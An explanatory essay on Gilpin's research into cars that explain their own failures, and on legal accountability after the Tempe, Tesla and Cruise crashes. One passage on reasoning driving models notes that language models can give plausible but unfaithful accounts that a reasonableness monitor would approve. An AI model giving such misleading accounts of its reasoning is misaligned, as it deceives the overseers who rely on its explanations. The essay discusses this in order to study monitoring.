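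Gilpin suggests that machines could learn some of the rules that their monitors lack. A script extracted 221 rules for the monitors from the Massachusetts driver's manual, and she reduced them to 90. She also tested a small robot car on 15 courses marked with cones. When an error recurred, the program wrote a new rule for the monitor. It wrote no rule after a normal run or an error that it classed as an exception. This is a modest start, because a car on public roads will encounter situations that no manual covers and that it cannot safely repeat.

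### Justifications and explanations

The thesis defines a justification as a statement of whether something is reasonable, and an explanation as one that also gives causes, context or consequences. By these definitions, ADE can explain the skid, because its physics model links the loss of traction to the forces on the wheels. It can partly explain the simulated crash, since it identifies the conflict between the parts and the danger that followed. For the vision system it gives only a justification, because the monitor can show why the labels were unreasonable together but not why the network produced them.

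Gilpin designed the monitors for parts whose inner workings are secret or unreadable, and she calls the monitors' outputs justifications. She also argues that people are no better at explaining what they perceive. Someone who smells smoke in a building cannot say why it smells like smoke, but can explain that they told everyone to leave because they smelled it.

The comparison works for decisions. If a car brakes because its lidar detected a large moving object, a passenger does not need to know how the lidar software found the object's edges. The comparison works less well after a failure, because an engineer who has to stop the labels from switching needs to know what caused the switching, and ADE only shows where to look. Gilpin proposes combining monitors with methods that examine a network's internal representations, so ADE would still rely on the kind of post-hoc explanation that she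 considers inadequate on its own.

### After the thesis

Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal presented ADE at a data-science conference in *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). *Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023), a one-page paper, adds two aims. Gilpin wants machines to help people anticipate failures, whereas most current methods justify them afterwards. She also wants people to be able to correct a machine's explanation when it is wrong, as they can correct one another's. She proposes storing explanations in layers to allow this, so that people could add notes or a level of confidence.

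In the hamburger example, any reader of the explanation can see that the false step is "food is an animal", and withdrawing it would fix every other verdict that depends on it. Explanations made from separate statements have this advantage over saliency maps, which have no single step to withdraw. The paper reports no experiments, though, and does not say who would have the authority to make corrections.

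To anticipate failures, a machine must deal with things it has not encountered before. Gilpin (2023), in *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures*, gives the example of a truck carrying traffic lights. A vision system may correctly recognise the lights, but a car should not obey them. Her goal is for the machine to explain that the lights are unlit and moving at the same speed as the truck, so they are not there to control traffic. Data on real failures is scarce, and it would be unethical to collect more by driving into danger, so her group has been generating dangerous scenes artificially.

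In the talk *Explaining Self-Driving Cars for Accountable Autonomy* (2023), Gilpin described systems that combine neural networks with commonsense knowledge to catch errors the car has not seen before. Liu and Gilpin apply structured representations to what they call "introspective perception" in *Frame-Based Scenes Understanding* (2025). A frame is a template with slots to fill, and the thesis's monitors already use frames when they record a mailbox as the actor in a MOVE. The newer work therefore continues the thesis's attempt to describe what a car perceives in a form that a program can reason about.

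### Cars with fewer separate parts

ADE depends on a machine having parts whose outputs can conflict, and Gilpin says that a designer must know how the machine is divided before applying ADE. End-to-end driving models make this harder because a single trained network handles most of the processing between the sensors and the planned path. *Interpretable End-to-End Driving Model for Implicit Scene Understanding* (2023) describes a model that combines lidar and camera data inside the network. The network represents the whole scene as one long list of numbers, which the planner uses. Such a car has no separate lidar result to compare with a mistaken camera result.

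The designers also trained that model on additional perception tasks, whose outputs people can view. A monitor could check those outputs for implausible results, such as a mailbox crossing the street. But the planner uses the list of numbers rather than these outputs, so sensible outputs would not prove that the planner had used the same information. To keep ADE's main advantage, a manufacturer would need to run a second system that detects obstacles directly from the sensors. The brakes and steering would still be separate, so the tactics monitor could work much as before.

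Some newer models reason about a scene as well as choosing an action. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles* research page lists Alpamayo 1 (October 2025), which links reasoning to the prediction of a car's actions and is meant for rare situations. If a driving model stated its reasoning in words, ADE would not have to translate sensor readings into statements, and a monitor could check each sentence. However, the reasoning and the action would come from the same model, so their agreement would not be independent evidence. Language models also often leave out what influenced their answers, and a monitor that tests only for reasonableness would approve a plausible but false account.

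Checking the model's explanations against the car's other systems would be more useful. If the stated reason for slowing is a cyclist ahead, a separate lidar program can check for an object there. If the explanation is that the car is giving way, but the car is accelerating, the tactics monitor can detect the contradiction without any information about the network.

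## Whether explanations make anyone accountable

Gilpin's second claim is that explanations help people to compensate the victim of a crash, fix the car or put someone on trial, though even a correct explanation does none of these by itself. The thesis supports this claim by comparing machines with people before the law. In Gilpin's view, a legal investigation depends on accounts of the bad behaviour and on an explanation from whoever is accused of it. A complex machine cannot give such an explanation without a great deal of work by engineers.

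### Cars as witnesses

Gilpin was interested in vehicle law before the Tempe crash. *The Veicl Act* (Bose, Gilpin and colleagues, 2016), published in the *Willamette Law Review*, proposed legislation on the safety and security of modern vehicles. In the 2018 talk, Gilpin wanted both ordinary and self-driving cars to supply evidence after a crash, so that drivers no longer had to rely on their word against someone else's. She also wanted outsiders to be able to evaluate the cars' software and the data they record.

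The demand that each side in a court case be able to challenge an explanation dates back to the slides for this talk. Gilpin wants someone to correct or disable any part whose explanation is inadequate or inappropriate.

Even someone who has a car's log may be unable to read it, because manufacturers do not publish the codes it uses. One line in Gilpin's simulated Toyota Prius log consists of a time, the code B1 and the number 81.83 twice, which means that both front wheels were turning at 81.83 km/h. The codes differ between makes and models, and researchers have to work them out by experiment. Gilpin's group had only ten codes for its simulation, and no logs from real crashes.

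Publishing crash data could conflict with privacy law. According to EPIC's *State Auto Black Boxes Policy*, a page by a US privacy organisation, Colorado treats the data in a car's crash recorder as the driver's personal information. Collecting or distributing it without consent is punishable by up to eighteen months in prison. But the law exempts litigation and court orders, so it limits Gilpin's proposal for open data more than the proposal for evidence in court.

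Gilpin goes further in her thesis than in the talk, writing that autonomous vehicles will need to defend their actions and "testify". She calls the explanation of a whole system "an unbiased account of what happened and why", but nothing in the design guarantees that it would be unbiased.

A court would need explanations that are faithful as well as clear. Gilpin's lecture slides, *Explaining Explanations in AI*, list liability as a reason why interpretability matters and "explaining the wrong thing" as a danger of incomplete explanations. In a liability case, a clear but false explanation is worse than a confusing one, because lawyers can ask an expert to clarify the confusing one but may never notice that the clear one is false.

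### Explaining is not the same as answering for it

Gilpin and her co-authors acknowledged in 2019 that a system can give a good outside explanation without settling who or what is responsible. They added that people who disagree with a system's output need recourse and should be able to change the system.

The Tempe crash, which they discuss, shows why an explanation may not settle responsibility. They suggest that the crash might not have happened if Uber had adjusted an error detector, if it had been daytime, or if Herzberg had walked more slowly. The NTSB's findings suggest that an attentive driver or working emergency brakes might also have prevented it. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they implicate different people. To choose between them, a court has to decide who had a duty to act differently, which it cannot determine from a car's logs.

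The error detector also shows the danger of relying on early explanations. Gilpin and colleagues accepted reports from May 2018 that the software had dismissed Herzberg as a false alarm, but the NTSB's final report gave a different account.

*Explainability*, guidance for the car industry by the Oxford researchers Omeiza and Kunze, describes accountability as an exchange. One side asks for answers and for the problem to be put right, and the other answers and accepts responsibility if necessary. A car could give some of the answers, but it cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so a person or company still has to accept responsibility.

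Omeiza and Kunze also describe explanations that link a car's actions to what it observed and to the rules of the road. These would be more useful to a court than a list of causes, because they give a standard for judging the car's behaviour. But the researchers had to work out for themselves what each explanation implied about accountability.

### What happened after Tempe

Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. On 4 March 2019, Yavapai's chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that Polk's office gave no further reasons. The decision came eight months before the NTSB's final report. Fortune (2019) reported that Polk wanted the police to investigate the safety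 driver, Rafaela Vasquez, further.

Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, so their claim never led a court to decide whether the car was defective. According to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. If she completed it, a court could reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour.

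By the time prosecutors charged Vasquez, they had a much better explanation of the crash than exists for most crashes. The NTSB had traced it to Uber and state regulators as well as to Vasquez, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges. This shows that a detailed explanation need not lead to consequences for everyone whose failures it identifies. The prosecutors may still have been right to charge only Vasquez, since a poor safety culture is not necessarily a crime.

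US law also bars the NTSB's reports, including its conclusions about cause, from evidence in civil suits for damages. An injured person's lawyers can use the factual records, but their own experts have to explain what those records mean.

A program that turned a car's log into a readable explanation could save the family of someone killed in an ordinary crash a great deal of time and money. Without one, they may have only a log they cannot read. Critics of Gilpin's proposal can point out that the NTSB completed its investigation without a self-explaining car, but that investigation took twenty months, and the NTSB investigates only a small share of serious road crashes.

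The explanation system would not need to be in the car, since ADE worked from a finished log. If the law requires manufacturers to keep the right data, experts for each side can produce their own explanations later and argue about them. The hard part is deciding what to keep, since lidar readings alone would not show that Uber's software had discarded Herzberg's past positions. Gilpin's demand that machines keep internal reports is strongest here, because nobody can reliably recover a reason that the machine never recorded.

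### Liability without reasons

Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. The injured person has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not why a driverless car took a particular path. If the car drives into a wall on a clear day, a court might infer a defect from the crash itself. David Vladeck, a law professor whom Gilpin and her co-authors cite, argued in 2014 for strict liability in driverless-car crashes that nobody can explain.

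British law goes further for people hurt by self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer must pay if the car causes an accident while driving itself, and the victim need not prove a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. A victim can therefore receive compensation before anyone has explained the crash, though the insurer may still need an explanation to get its money back.

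Strict liability often requires more explanation than its name suggests. Many US courts decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. To answer that for the Tempe crash, a lawyer would need to know about the one-second braking delay and the disabled Volvo system. Strict liability also does not settle how to divide blame among several parties.

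A case against Tesla shows that a court can hold a company liable for a crash without an explanation from the system itself. In 2019, a Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone, and his foot was on the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

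The claims that reached the jury were that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. The jury could judge both points without an account of Autopilot's reasoning in the last few seconds.

It did need evidence, and the plaintiffs had trouble getting it. The *Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said for years that it did not have important data from the crash. An expert hired by the plaintiffs then examined the car's computer and found that the car had sent the data to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla eventually found its copy and denied hiding it on purpose. The case strongly supports Gilpin's demand for access to data but gives much less support to the idea that the car must explain itself.

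### When the company controls the explanation

A manufacturer that designs a car's explanations can slant them in its own favour without making them false. It could set a high threshold for recording a warning, or describe a software delay as time allowed for the driver to respond. In Tempe, that description of the delay would have been true, but it would have drawn attention to Vasquez rather than to the engineers who chose the delay.

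Gilpin's best reply is that people should be able to challenge the explanation. With an argument tree, an opposing expert could challenge it one statement at a time. Courts also hear witnesses who have something to gain, and let the other side question them. But the expert can challenge only the statements in the tree. To find out what the manufacturer left out, the expert needs the sensor data and probably the code. So Gilpin's demands work best together, and a right to an explanation without the data behind it could help the manufacturer more than the victim.

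The case of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, suggests that the people speaking for a machine can be a bigger problem than the machine's explanation. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise said in its recall notice that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

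The next day, Cruise staff showed video of the crash to regulators. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that the staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself" and had not mentioned the dragging. Internet problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings. Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, also left out the dragging.

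California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. In an agreement with federal prosecutors, it also admitted to submitting a false report to influence an investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine.

A self-explaining car could have helped Cruise's engineers by reporting at once that it had pulled over because it detected a side impact. But the regulators punished a failure to disclose the dragging by people who already knew about it, so the car's report would have informed the regulators only if it went to them directly. California's suspension resembles Gilpin's rule that someone should correct or disable a part whose explanation is inadequate, but the inadequate explanation came from the company, and the regulator took the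 whole driverless fleet off the road.

### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main laws on automated vehicles in the EU, Britain or the United States requires a car to explain itself in the way Gilpin proposes. All of them give someone access to information after a crash:

| Law | Does it demand data? | Does it demand an explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive (2024) | Yes, when a court orders disclosure | Sometimes: a court can require the company to make its evidence understandable |
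| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes, when inspectors or regulators ask | From people, but not from the car |
| US crash-reporting order (2021, amended 2025) | Yes, after certain crashes | Only the company's description of the crash |

The EU directive comes closest to Gilpin's proposals. It covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. If this rule had applied in the Benavides case, Tesla would have had a strong reason to look harder for its data.

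The directive also helps people who cannot explain a complex product. A court must presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove. This makes a model's opacity a problem for the manufacturer, and may encourage companies to build systems that can explain themselves, since a good explanation could rebut the presumption. But a company could also rely on test results or pay the claims.

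The UK act creates inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving cars. They can obtain evidence and require people to provide information, but their purpose is to improve safety, not to establish blame. The act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information about safety, the kind of conduct that got Cruise into trouble. Penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

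An earlier proposal in Britain was closer to Gilpin's view. Omeiza and Kunze note that a consultation by the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, quoted the National Physical Laboratory's recommendation that investigators be able to interrogate automated systems after an incident. It also said that decisions "must be explainable" and that cars should store key data from before, during and after a crash.

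In the United States, NHTSA's order requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds before impact. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report the most serious ones. They provide facts such as the car's speed, along with a written description, which they can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. The order does not give an injured person a right to an explanation.

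The SELF DRIVE Act, a proposed bill, would require manufacturers to make a safety case, a structured argument that a car is safe enough. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, states could not restrict a self-driving car if its manufacturer's safety case met the requirements. Upstream, a vehicle-security company, writes in *The SELF DRIVE Act Returns* that the bill would also create a national store of crash reports.

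A safety case requires the company to justify the car's safety before anyone gets hurt. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) favours this approach for machine learning in general, and says manufacturers should show that a system is safe before it goes into wide use. It also calls for an independent body to analyse crashes and near misses, and for rules that force companies to fix the causes. This would give the public some of the accountability that Gilpin wants without depending on explanations generated by the machine. The independent body would still need to understand the failures, and better internal records would make that easier.

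The proposed federal rules would also not cover many cars already on the road. The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, objected in testimony to Congress in January 2026 that the legislation left out cars that steer and control their speed but need constant supervision by a driver, such as the Tesla in the Benavides case.
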